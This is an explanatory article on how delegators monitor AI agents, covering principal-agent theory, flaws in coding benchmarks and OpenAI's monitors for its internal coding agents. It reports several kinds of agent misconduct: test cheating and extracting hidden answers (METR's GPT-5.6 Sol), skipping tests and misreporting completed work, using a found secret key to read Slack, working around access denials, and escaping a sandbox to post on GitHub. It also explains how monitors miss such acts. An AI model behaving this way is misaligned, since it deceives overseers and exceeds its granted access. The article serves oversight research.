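# Monitoring work delegated to AI agents: what is watched, how it is seen, and what privacy and network shape allow

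## What monitoring delegated work means, and five ways to classify it

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or placing orders, usually with a large language model choosing each step. People now give agents whole tasks, and agents give parts of those tasks to other agents. Whoever hands over a task has to find out how the work is going and whether the agent did it properly. Ways to do this range from glancing at the finished report to keeping a live record of every step.

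*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as a series of decisions about who does what, along with a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability and a way to establish trust between the parties. The delegator is the person or agent that hands over the task, and the delegatee is the agent that carries it out. The transfer of authority separates delegation from an ordinary call to software. For example, an agent with authority to issue refunds can pay out money without asking first, and somebody has to answer for it if the money goes to the wrong customers.

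The same paper defines monitoring as the systematic observing, measuring and verifying of a delegated task's state, progress and outcome. A delegator may use it to check whether the delegatee kept to the agreement, detect a failure, step in while there is still time, or build up a track record for choosing future delegatees. These uses need different kinds of monitoring. For example, checking only the finished work is enough to settle a payment, but it comes too late for the delegator to step in.

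An agent's track record can also mislead. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how much autonomy to grant an agent, distinguishes the agent's success rate before anyone corrects its output from the quality of what the whole system delivers. If a reviewer quietly fixes the agent's mistakes, the quality of the delivered work stays high and hides the agent's low success rate.

### Why the delegator sees less than the delegatee

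Economists have studied this situation for half a century as the principal-agent problem, where the principal is the delegator and the agent is the delegatee. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined an agency relationship as a contract under which one party engages another to perform a service and gives it some decision-making authority. They identified three costs: what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guaranteeing good conduct (bonding), and the harm from decisions that still differ from what the principal would have wanted (residual loss). Residual loss rarely falls to zero, so a sensible principal stops adding monitoring when more of it would cost more than it saves.

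Jensen and Meckling define monitoring more broadly than *Intelligent AI Delegation* does. In a footnote, they include budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules, which control the agent's behaviour without necessarily revealing it. The narrower sense is the useful one for AI agents, because a spending cap limits the damage an agent can do but doesn't show the delegator how the agent spent the money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's three costs to AI and notes that giving an agent wider rights to act lowers the cost of monitoring, because the principal reviews less, but raises the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong.

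The result of delegated work is limited evidence of how the agent behaved when the agent acts in private and its actions only change the odds of a good outcome. Holmstrom (1979) analysed such cases in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give the example of a gold mine in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. A miner who works hard makes a rich find with probability 2/3, and a miner who shirks makes one with probability 1/3. An employer who sees only the gold therefore learns only a little about the miner's effort, since even a hard worker makes a poor find one time in three. More information can help if it adds to what the result already reveals about the agent's conduct, a condition that Holmström (2016) restates in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*.

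Rauba and colleagues also list what a language-model agent knows or contains that its supervisor cannot readily see. Each agent works from its own context window, the limited text the model can consider at once, so a sub-agent may have read documents that the supervisor never saw. The agent's parameters shape its behaviour, but it is very hard to work out what they compute, even with access to their values. Its reasoning text may stay hidden, or reach the supervisor only as an explanation written afterwards. Economists call the problem moral hazard when an agent's actions are hidden, and adverse selection when its qualities are hidden before it is hired. Monitoring during the work addresses moral hazard, while adverse selection calls for testing the agent before assigning it the task.

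Researchers disagree about how far AI agents have interests of their own to conceal. Rauba and colleagues point to experiments, mostly in simulated settings, in which models pursued covert goals and deceived their overseers. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they concede in a footnote that models in controlled settings can already tailor their behaviour to an evaluation. The case for monitoring does not depend on who is right. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), unequal information can lead an agent to act against the principal's wishes even when their incentives are identical. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two examples. One agent, told to resolve support tickets quickly, closes them unresolved because the instruction left out what the principal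 meant. Another acts on a vendor's web page that the principal never sees and would have distrusted.

Users report much the same. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities for cases in which an agent handled a task in ways its user had not expected. They found 4,367 posts describing at least one such failure and sorted the failures into 23 kinds, including overstepping the granted authority, misreporting what the agent had done, and running on without making progress. They then presented scenarios to 73 experienced users, who rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice. The study did not measure whether participants would actually have missed these failures. But participants who found a failure plausible and had not experienced it rated it as harder to notice than those who had, which gives little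 reason to think that people who haven't experienced a failure underestimate the difficulty.

Delegators have to choose what to monitor, because watching everything can defeat the purpose of delegating. In one post that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, a user complains that supervising the agent takes several times longer than doing the job alone. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) makes the more general point that agents become more valuable as people inspect them less, and that accountability then depends on whatever replaces the inspection.

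### The five dimensions

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for such replacements, assessed three measures. An agent identifier marks a message or transaction as coming from an AI agent, possibly a particular one, and can include details such as the agent's developer, permissions and safety record. Real-time monitoring flags or blocks problematic behaviour as it happens, and need not store anything. It suits violations that a system can recognise immediately, such as exceeding a spending limit. Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events later, which matters for harms that take months to appear. Chan and colleagues wrote largely with regulators and the companies that run agents in mind. They warned that more detailed records are more informative but also more dangerous to privacy.

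Tomašev and colleagues classify monitoring from the delegator's side along five dimensions, each with a lightweight and an intensive option. The scheme is conceptual. They ran no experiments on it, so they offer no evidence of how many failures each option catches or what resources it requires. *AESP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents that handle money for people, also describes the paper as a conceptual treatment that leaves implementation open. The five dimensions are as follows, reworded slightly for clarity.

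| Dimension | The choice | Lightweight option | Intensive option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | What the delegator checks | Outcome-level: the finished result only | Process-level: intermediate states, resources used and methods, while the work goes on |
| Observability | How news of the work arrives | Indirect: inference from effects in a shared environment, such as changed files | Direct: status messages, notifications or event streams from the delegatee |
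| Transparency | How far the delegator sees into the delegatee | Black-box: inputs, outputs and visible actions | White-box: also reasoning text, memory or other internal states |
| Privacy | How the delegator gains assurance about work on sensitive data | Full disclosure: the delegatee shows all data and intermediate products | Cryptographic: a proof or encrypted computation, without sight of the data |
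| Topology | How far monitoring reaches when agents pass work on | One-link: the immediate delegatee only | Transitive: agents further down, through signed reports by those in between |

Tomašev and colleagues use two terms in more than one sense. "Direct" names both an observability option and a topology option, but direct status messages are classed as intensive, whereas "direct" topology, which means watching only one's own delegatee, is classed as lightweight. "One-link monitoring" is a clearer name for the topology option. "Transparency" names the whole third dimension and also appears in "Full Transparency", the lightweight option on privacy. Calling that option "full disclosure" avoids the confusion.

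"Lightweight" in the column headings refers to effort and has little to do with how much the delegator sees. Full disclosure counts as lightweight on privacy because showing the data is easy, though it reveals far more than a cryptographic proof does.

### One task under each option

Suppose a firm asks an outside company's analysis agent to explain why the firm's sales fell last quarter. The firm supplies confidential sales records that include customer names. The agent compares them with the outside company's benchmark figures on other businesses, which the company is not allowed to share. The agent writes the report itself but has a second agent make the charts, a step called re-delegation. The analysis agent wrongly drops all refunds because their rows lack a region code, so the fall in sales looks smaller than it was. It also sends the chart agent the full records, including customer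 names, when regional totals would have been enough.

With outcome-level monitoring, the firm judges the finished report by pass or fail, a score or written comments. The report reads well, but the firm won't notice the missing refunds unless someone compares the report's totals with the accounts. The charts also don't show that a second agent received the customers' names. With process-level monitoring, the firm follows the intermediate tables and the methods, so it can see the number of rows shrink after the cleaning step. Tomašev and colleagues consider process-level monitoring essential for tasks that run long, carry high stakes or depend on how the agent does the work as much as on what it produces. The sales analysis is in the last group because it uses confidential data.

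The firm can learn of those steps in two ways. With indirect monitoring, it can watch files appear in a folder it shares with the agent and notice that the cleaned table has fewer rows than the source. This intrudes less, but it may be imprecise, and it fails where the delegator cannot see the whole environment. For example, a transfer to the chart agent leaves no trace in the folder. With direct monitoring, the agent sends messages, such as when it starts, reaches a checkpoint or comes close to its budget. The firm learns sooner and in more detail, but only what the agent reports. Here, a message that reads "data cleaned successfully" would be sincere but unhelpful. The smaller file is better evidence, even though it comes from indirect monitoring, the lightweight option.

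Transparency determines whether the firm can find out why the refunds disappeared. Black-box monitoring shows the records going in, the report coming out and the visible actions in between. Often nothing more is available, because the delegatee is a proprietary model or somebody else's service. White-box monitoring would add the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers. There the firm might read that the agent left the refunds out because they were awkward to group by region. This text is useful, but Tomašev and colleagues caution that it does not always match the model's true internal state. They make this point while discussing black-box monitoring, but it matters at least as much to a delegator who has white-box access and relies on what it shows.

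There are also stages in between. Tomašev and colleagues sketch an extension to the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data, with four levels of reporting. The first indicates only that the agent is running. The second adds changes to its high-level plan, the third adds its chain of thought, and the fourth adds its full state. The delegator and delegatee would negotiate the level, and a human overseer could subscribe to whichever level suits them.

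In this example, the firm already owns the sales records, but the agent must keep the benchmark data on other businesses private from it. Full disclosure would let the firm retrace the comparison line by line, but it would also expose those businesses' data. With cryptographic monitoring, the agent would instead supply something like a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. The firm could then be sure that the agreed program had run on every record, including refunds, provided it had asked for proof of exactly that. The proof would not show whether the program was a good way to explain a fall in sales. The firm's own records also need protection, since a detailed activity log can become a second copy of them. For sensitive work, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service issue anonymised or pseudonymised progress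 statements in place of the raw logs.

Under one-link monitoring, the firm watches only the analysis agent. It may never discover that the chart agent exists and holds a list of customers, because the firm has no contract with the chart agent and the outside company may prefer not to reveal its suppliers. Under transitive monitoring, the analysis agent also reports on the chart agent's work in an attestation, which is a cryptographically signed statement. The analysis agent could truthfully report that the charts are complete and of good quality without revealing the leak. The firm learns that the customer names were shared only if the attestation must list the data the agents exchanged.

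A delegator can combine the options, and Tomašev and colleagues expect a robust system to use several. But the choices are not fully independent. White-box access to the analysis agent's memory would expose the benchmark data that cryptographic monitoring is meant to hide, and process-level monitoring on the first link does not cover a step on the second.

### When to look, and how much

Timing is not one of the five dimensions, but elsewhere in the paper Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. A live stream of the analysis agent's actions would be continuous, a status request every hour periodic, and an alert whenever data leaves the agreed workspace event-triggered. If the customer names go out at five past ten, the stream shows it immediately to anyone watching, and an hourly check can reveal it at eleven. The alert is quick and uses few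 resources, but it exists only if somebody foresaw that kind of event. For this reason among others, delegator and delegatee should agree before the work begins on how often reports come, who inspects the underlying data (possibly a third party), and what the inspector may see.

How much monitoring a task deserves depends on its features. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven, including criticality, duration and verifiability. Checks are more valuable when a task is more critical, meaning that the consequences would be more severe if the work went wrong. Duration matters because an early mistake in a task of several days can undermine all the later work that depends on it. Open-ended research is hard to verify because it gives the delegator little to test at the end, whereas program code may come with tests and a mathematical proof with a formal checker. For tasks that are hard to verify, Tomašev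 and colleagues propose dividing the work until someone or something can verify the result of each piece, and delegating only then.

The fourth feature, reversibility, also determines how the delegator responds to a failure. When a reversible sub-task fails, the system can give it to another agent. A failure in an irreversible and critical sub-task should trigger immediate termination or a call to a human. The sales example contains both kinds of step, which shows that the features apply to individual steps at least as much as to the whole task. The firm can rerun a faulty analysis, but it cannot take back the customers' names once they have leaked, so it could reasonably check the arithmetic at the end and guard the movement of data from the start.

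Monitoring can also be excessive. For short, routine tasks with little at stake, negotiating and verifying may take more effort than the work is worth, and Tomašev and colleagues would exempt these tasks from the whole process. Overseers who are asked to verify too many small steps also get used to the requests and eventually approve them without checking properly.

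## Coding tasks judged by their results

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that programming accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public API, more than any other kind of work. Outcome-level monitoring is also easiest to defend for programming, because a delegator can run the finished code and see whether it works. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug, for example, can run tests or read the change before accepting it. How much the developer learns this way depends on how often the tests and reviewers are wrong.

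### How acceptance tests work

An acceptance test runs the changed program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, applies such tests on a large scale. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each task is based on a reported bug that someone has already fixed in an open-source project. The agent receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a change to that code. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The other set, called regression tests, passed before the change and should still pass, which helps catch patches that break something else. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

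Tests can pass bad work when none of them covers the faulty part, and they can reject good work when they require something the task didn't ask for. In one SWE-bench task, the agent has to make a diagram tool read the type hints in Python code. The tests require a helper function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task description, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails.

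A hypothetical example shows how these errors affect the work a developer accepts. An agent submits 1,000 changes, of which 70% are sound, and the tests pass 95% of the sound changes and 40% of the unsound ones. The developer accepts the 665 sound and 120 unsound changes that pass, so about 15% of the accepted work is unsound, even though the tests reject 180 of the 300 unsound changes. The tests also reject 35 sound changes. The unsound share of accepted work also depends on the agent. With the same tests, it would be about 30% if half of the agent's changes were sound and about 4% if 90% were.

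### How often tests pass bad work

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgment of maintainers, the developers who decide which changes enter a project. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after engineers had screened the original benchmark for faulty tests. Four active maintainers from three of the set's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches by five models. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch, although they could sometimes have guessed.

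The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was still, on average, about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

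Some of these patches worked. The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the fault, breaking other code, or being poorly written, for example too verbose or inconsistent with the project's standards. Projects have good reason to refuse poor code, since somebody has to maintain it later. But the 24 points measure how often tests pass work that the owner would send back, which is more often than they pass work that fails to run properly. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would usually revise a patch after a first review. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

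How capable an agent looks depends heavily on how its work is judged. METR often expresses capability as a time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers decided what counted as success. METR considers these estimates unstable but the large gap between them reliable.

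Human review is also an outcome-level check, and reviewers make errors. The maintainers approved only 68% of the patches that their own projects had once accepted. They reviewed them without the projects' usual automated checks and long after the original discussion, so everyday reviewing may be more consistent. But a delegator who replaces tests with a reviewer still needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong.

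### How often tests reject good work

METR found little sign that good work fails the tests. Its maintainers looked at a small, non-random sample of failed patches from 27 tasks and found a valid patch among them for only one task.

OpenAI found faults far more often among the hardest tasks. It audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the task description had faults serious enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5%, the tests enforced implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, as in the "get_annotation" case. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. In one such task, the agent has to correct a mathematical function that misses a particular root. The original fix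 corrected three separate faults in that function and the tests cover all three, so an agent that fixes only the fault described fails.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, if none of the others are flawed. Epoch AI, a research institute, has put the share of flawed tasks lower, at 5% to 10%, reasoning that project maintainers had accepted every original fix and three people had checked each task. A higher figure is to be expected from OpenAI's audit because it looked at tasks that models rarely solve. Models keep failing a task if its tests reject correct patches, so faulty tests are concentrated in that group.

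OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that recommendation after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then examined separately. The agents' review, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken.

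This audit also found tests that could pass an incomplete fix. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature. In the agents' review, the figure was 4.1%. Such tests are easy to miss in daily work because a bad change that passes looks like any other success, whereas rejecting a good change produces a failure the developer can investigate.

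The rates don't apply to a company's own projects. Benchmark tests usually come from one person's fix for one bug, and the benchmark uses them to judge solutions their author never imagined. A developer who delegates a task can write tests for that task and correct them when they turn out to be wrong. The audits show that this takes a lot of work, since each benchmark had passed some quality control before experts found faults in it.

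### When the agent works towards the test

The calculation above assumes that tests let through a fixed 40% of unsound changes. That share rises if the agent looks for ways to pass without doing the task. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated in more of its runs than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

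The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced less cheating. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published text, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

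A cheating run and an honest run could end with the same score, and METR could tell them apart only with evidence of what the model had done during the run. OpenAI had a similar experience with SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Its patch passed, but this was poor evidence of how the model would do on a fault that nobody had yet fixed.

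Users see the same behaviour outside benchmarks. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase one complaint about an agent that was supposed to make failing tests pass but marked them to be skipped. Such reports made up only 1.9% of the failures they collected from Reddit. Reports of agents claiming to have done something they hadn't were more common, at 10.3%. In one, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one of them had not really changed.

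### When a second signal is worth having

Looking at the process costs time, so a delegator needs a way to decide whether it adds anything. Holmström's 1979 paper puts his condition for useful information into a formula. Call the result *x*, the further signal *y* and the agent's conduct *a*. The signal is worthless if the probability of seeing a given result and signal together can split into two factors:

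*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*)

The agent's conduct appears only in the factor *h*, which does not contain the signal. Once the delegator knows the result, the chance of seeing any particular signal is therefore the same whatever the agent did, so the signal adds no information about the agent's conduct. If the probability does not split this way, the signal is worth having.

A message from the agent that the tests passed adds no information if the developer has already run them. A record that the agent opened the file with the expected answers adds a lot, because an honest agent has much less reason to open it. Even a very long log adds no information if honest and cheating runs would produce it equally often.

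In Holmström's model, the principal uses the signal to set the agent's pay. A software agent isn't paid, but the same reasoning applies to deciding whether to accept its work. The model also assumes that obtaining the signal takes no resources, whereas a delegator has to weigh the signal's value against the resources needed to obtain it.

To include such a signal in the earlier calculation, suppose a process check stops half of the unsound changes that passed the tests, along with 5% of the sound ones. Of the 785 accepted changes, it removes 60 unsound and about 33 sound ones. That leaves 60 unsound changes among roughly 692, or about 9% instead of 15%. If the check stopped the same share of sound and unsound changes, the figure would stay at 15%.

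The same check is less useful when the agent is better. If 90% of the changes are sound, the tests let through 855 sound changes and 40 unsound ones. The process check then stops 20 of the unsound changes and about 43 of the sound ones, so the developer holds up about two sound changes for each unsound one caught. That may still be worthwhile for a payment system, where one unsound change can be very expensive, but probably not for a prototype.

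### What developers watch in practice

Developers mostly look at results. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, all of whom used coding agents at work at least weekly. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning. They focused on setting limits and agreeing a plan with the agent before the run, and on reviewing the code afterwards. Those who noticed trouble during a run often relied on rough cues, such as the agent taking unusually long. Correcting an agent halfway worked badly for some, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

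Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that task size explains much of this, though they did not test the hypothesis. The developers divided their work into small pieces that they could test separately, and the agent finished each piece quickly. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for Microsoft, the researchers' employer, and the interviews took place before agents took on many of the longer tasks they do now.

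Developers differed in how closely they read the agent's code. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect the developer to know exactly how the code worked. Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the changes, or assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan. One had the agent run the tests and show the results, because that was quicker than going through the code. Several participants recognised that this can work well if the developer has checked the tests. But if the agent also writes the tests and nobody reviews them, the evidence that the code is good comes from the agent that wrote it.

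Anthropic's usage data cover far more people, with millions of interactions analysed in late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data are consistent with that, but users also interrupted for other reasons, such as the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17% of interruptions) or the user already having enough help to go on alone (7%).

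Approving each step protects people less than it might seem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, although they reject 39% of its plans. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the 97% alone does not prove carelessness. For stronger evidence, Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which replaced one request partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

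An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The company used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also working in an artificial environment, where they would lose nothing if a file was destroyed, and may have been less careful than they would be with their own code. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, but he accepts that constant requests for approval don't lead to safe behaviour. Anthropic's earlier figures on approval come from before this change, when users had to opt out of approving each action.

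People seem to dislike supervising agents even when they like the results. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The labels recorded which value mattered to the writer, such as autonomy or dependability, and whether using the agent had satisfied it. Posts about what the agent delivered mostly described satisfied values, while posts about supervising it mostly described unsatisfied ones. Reddit posters are not typical users, and annoyed ones may have more reason to write about supervision. Still, monitoring that depends on people doing something they dislike will probably not last.

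### Neglect or good sense

Reviewing only the result makes sense for many of the tasks in these studies. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If the agent changes a few lines in a separate copy of the code, the developer can read every changed line and easily discard a bad attempt. Watching the agent for those 45 seconds would use up the time that delegation was meant to save, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people who have to approve step after step watch poorly.

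This defence covers only small tasks, but people also judge larger ones by their results. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The company suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who grant more freedom. Both explanations are plausible, but neither makes the result of a complex task easier to judge. The longest turns also grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat.

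A second weakness is that some failures leave the code intact. An agent may switch off a security control to get past an obstacle and still deliver a patch that passes every test. Participants in the survey by Mittal and colleagues rated this as one of the two most severe kinds of failure, along with leaking private information, and among the harder ones to notice. Only five of the 17 people who rated it said that it had happened to them, but a developer who looks only at the finished code would often be unable to tell. The developer needs either limits on what the agent can reach or a record of what it did. No one has to watch live, because software can read the record, as OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents does.

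Results alone are enough to judge a coding task when the task is small, the agent can't affect anything beyond the code under review, and somebody reads that code or has checked the tests. Treating a passed test as proof is closer to neglect, especially if the agent wrote the tests or had access to them. Participants in the survey generally started checking the work by hand after an agent had misreported it or gamed a test. One had made a habit of reading the changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

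On the five dimensions, this way of working has an outcome-level target. Observability is indirect when the developer inspects the changed files and runs the tests, and direct when the agent reports its own test results. The process is black-box in practice, because most of the interviewed developers didn't read the agent's reasoning even where the tool displayed it. Privacy relies on full disclosure of the code, which is rarely much of a concern for the developer because the code usually belongs to them or their employer. The topology is one-link. If the agent passes part of the job to other agents, their work arrives in the same patch, and the developer can't tell from the patch which agent did what or what access each had.

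## OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

A record of an agent's work can show failures that are not visible in the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated coding task in which a user asked the model GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and, without asking permission, used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. A user who saw only Astra's explanation of the duplicates might never have learned about the key.

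OpenAI uses one of its models to look for risky behaviour in the coding agents that its employees run. The monitoring is process-level, because it covers every step, and white-box, because it includes the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI has good reason to watch these agents closely, because they can use some company systems, read the code and documentation behind the company's safeguards and, in some cases, try to change those safeguards (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*).

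### How the monitor works

OpenAI published an account of the system in March 2026, after running it for five months. When an agent finishes a session, the monitor receives the full conversation, as Tarre explains. This includes the user's, developer's and agent's messages, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls (such as the commands it ran) and their results. The monitor, which at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, looks for anything that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the session ending, it categorises suspicious behaviour, rates its severity and alerts the teams that investigate. Human reviewers see only the conversations that appear problematic.

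The system covers more than 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest comes mainly from custom or local setups, so it is not a random sample, and agents there may behave differently.

The September 2026 version of the severity scale runs from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines level 3 as behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 applies when the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The two levels differ in the agent's purpose, which a deleted file does not reveal. This is one reason to give the monitor the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

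A simpler monitor could compare the agent's actions with fixed rules, but rules miss failures that look like ordinary work. *Cadence* (2026) reports a test of LivePlan, a monitor that looks for predefined patterns in an agent's actions and offers advice when it finds one. The agent failed 152 of 300 coding tasks, and in 35 of those failures (23%) the monitor never reacted. Two experts who examined these cases found that the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the problem. These were mistakes rather than misconduct, but misconduct can also look like ordinary work. A monitor has to understand the task to notice it, and a language model can at least attempt that.

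### What five months of alerts show

In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories, each the full record of one agent run. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from employees testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity.

Moderate alerts therefore came from roughly one run in 10,000 at most. With so many runs, even a low rate of false alarms would overwhelm the reviewers. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs would produce about 100,000 false alerts for every 10 million runs. OpenAI's monitor raises far fewer moderate alerts, but this could be because the agents rarely misbehave or because the monitor rarely detects it.

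The monitor also flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, along with others that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This shows that it can catch misbehaviour that people notice, but not how many cases it misses, because conspicuous misbehaviour is probably easier for the monitor to catch too. Suppose that agents misbehave in 100 sessions, conspicuously in 20 and subtly in 80. If employees report ten of the conspicuous cases, and the monitor catches all 20 conspicuous cases and half of the subtle ones, it has flagged everything employees reported but missed 40 cases.

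The number of reports also matters. Even if employees reported a random sample of all misbehaviour, a monitor that caught all of ten reported cases could still miss up to about a quarter of cases overall, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it caught all of 300, the limit would be about 1%.

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. The monitor got a perfect score in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but Tarre notes that OpenAI considers this test easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

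The alerts have still led to improvements. In one case, an agent got an "access denied" error and tried several ways around it before switching to a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that the wording of its instructions had encouraged the workarounds and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop.

### Checking a run while it is in progress

A review after the session comes too late to prevent damage. This problem became more pressing when OpenAI began internally using a model it had trained to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model often kept trying where earlier models had given up. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent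 an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment that should have blocked outside access, and made the submission. After incidents like this one, OpenAI paused access to the model.

Many safeguards judge one action at a time, blocking a forbidden action or asking the user to approve a sensitive one. But a long-running agent can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and together lead to something the user would never have approved. For example, copying a customer file into a working folder may be fine, and so may publishing the folder, but doing both leaks the file. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions as it unfolds. It can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the case and lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

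To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. This is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure, because OpenAI had designed them in response to incidents like these. The severity ratings also call for some caution, because one missed action was a command to shut down every process the agent had permission to shut down on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. After the test, OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

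A live monitor also has less information than one that reads a finished record. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) compares how well language models find errors in reasoning when they read it step by step and when they read it complete. Their miss rate was 42.2% step by step and 38.3% with the complete text. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faulty and faultless reasoning, was 0.614 step by step and 0.637 with the complete text, where guessing would give 0.5. The average difference is small, and the paper does not present it as an estimate of the penalty in real use.

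The choice of monitor mattered more. When monitors read step by step, the share of faultless texts they wrongly flagged ranged from about 3% to about 82%. A monitor at the high end would interrupt most sessions for no reason, and users would probably stop reading its alerts, much as they do with permission requests.

### Whether the reasoning text helps

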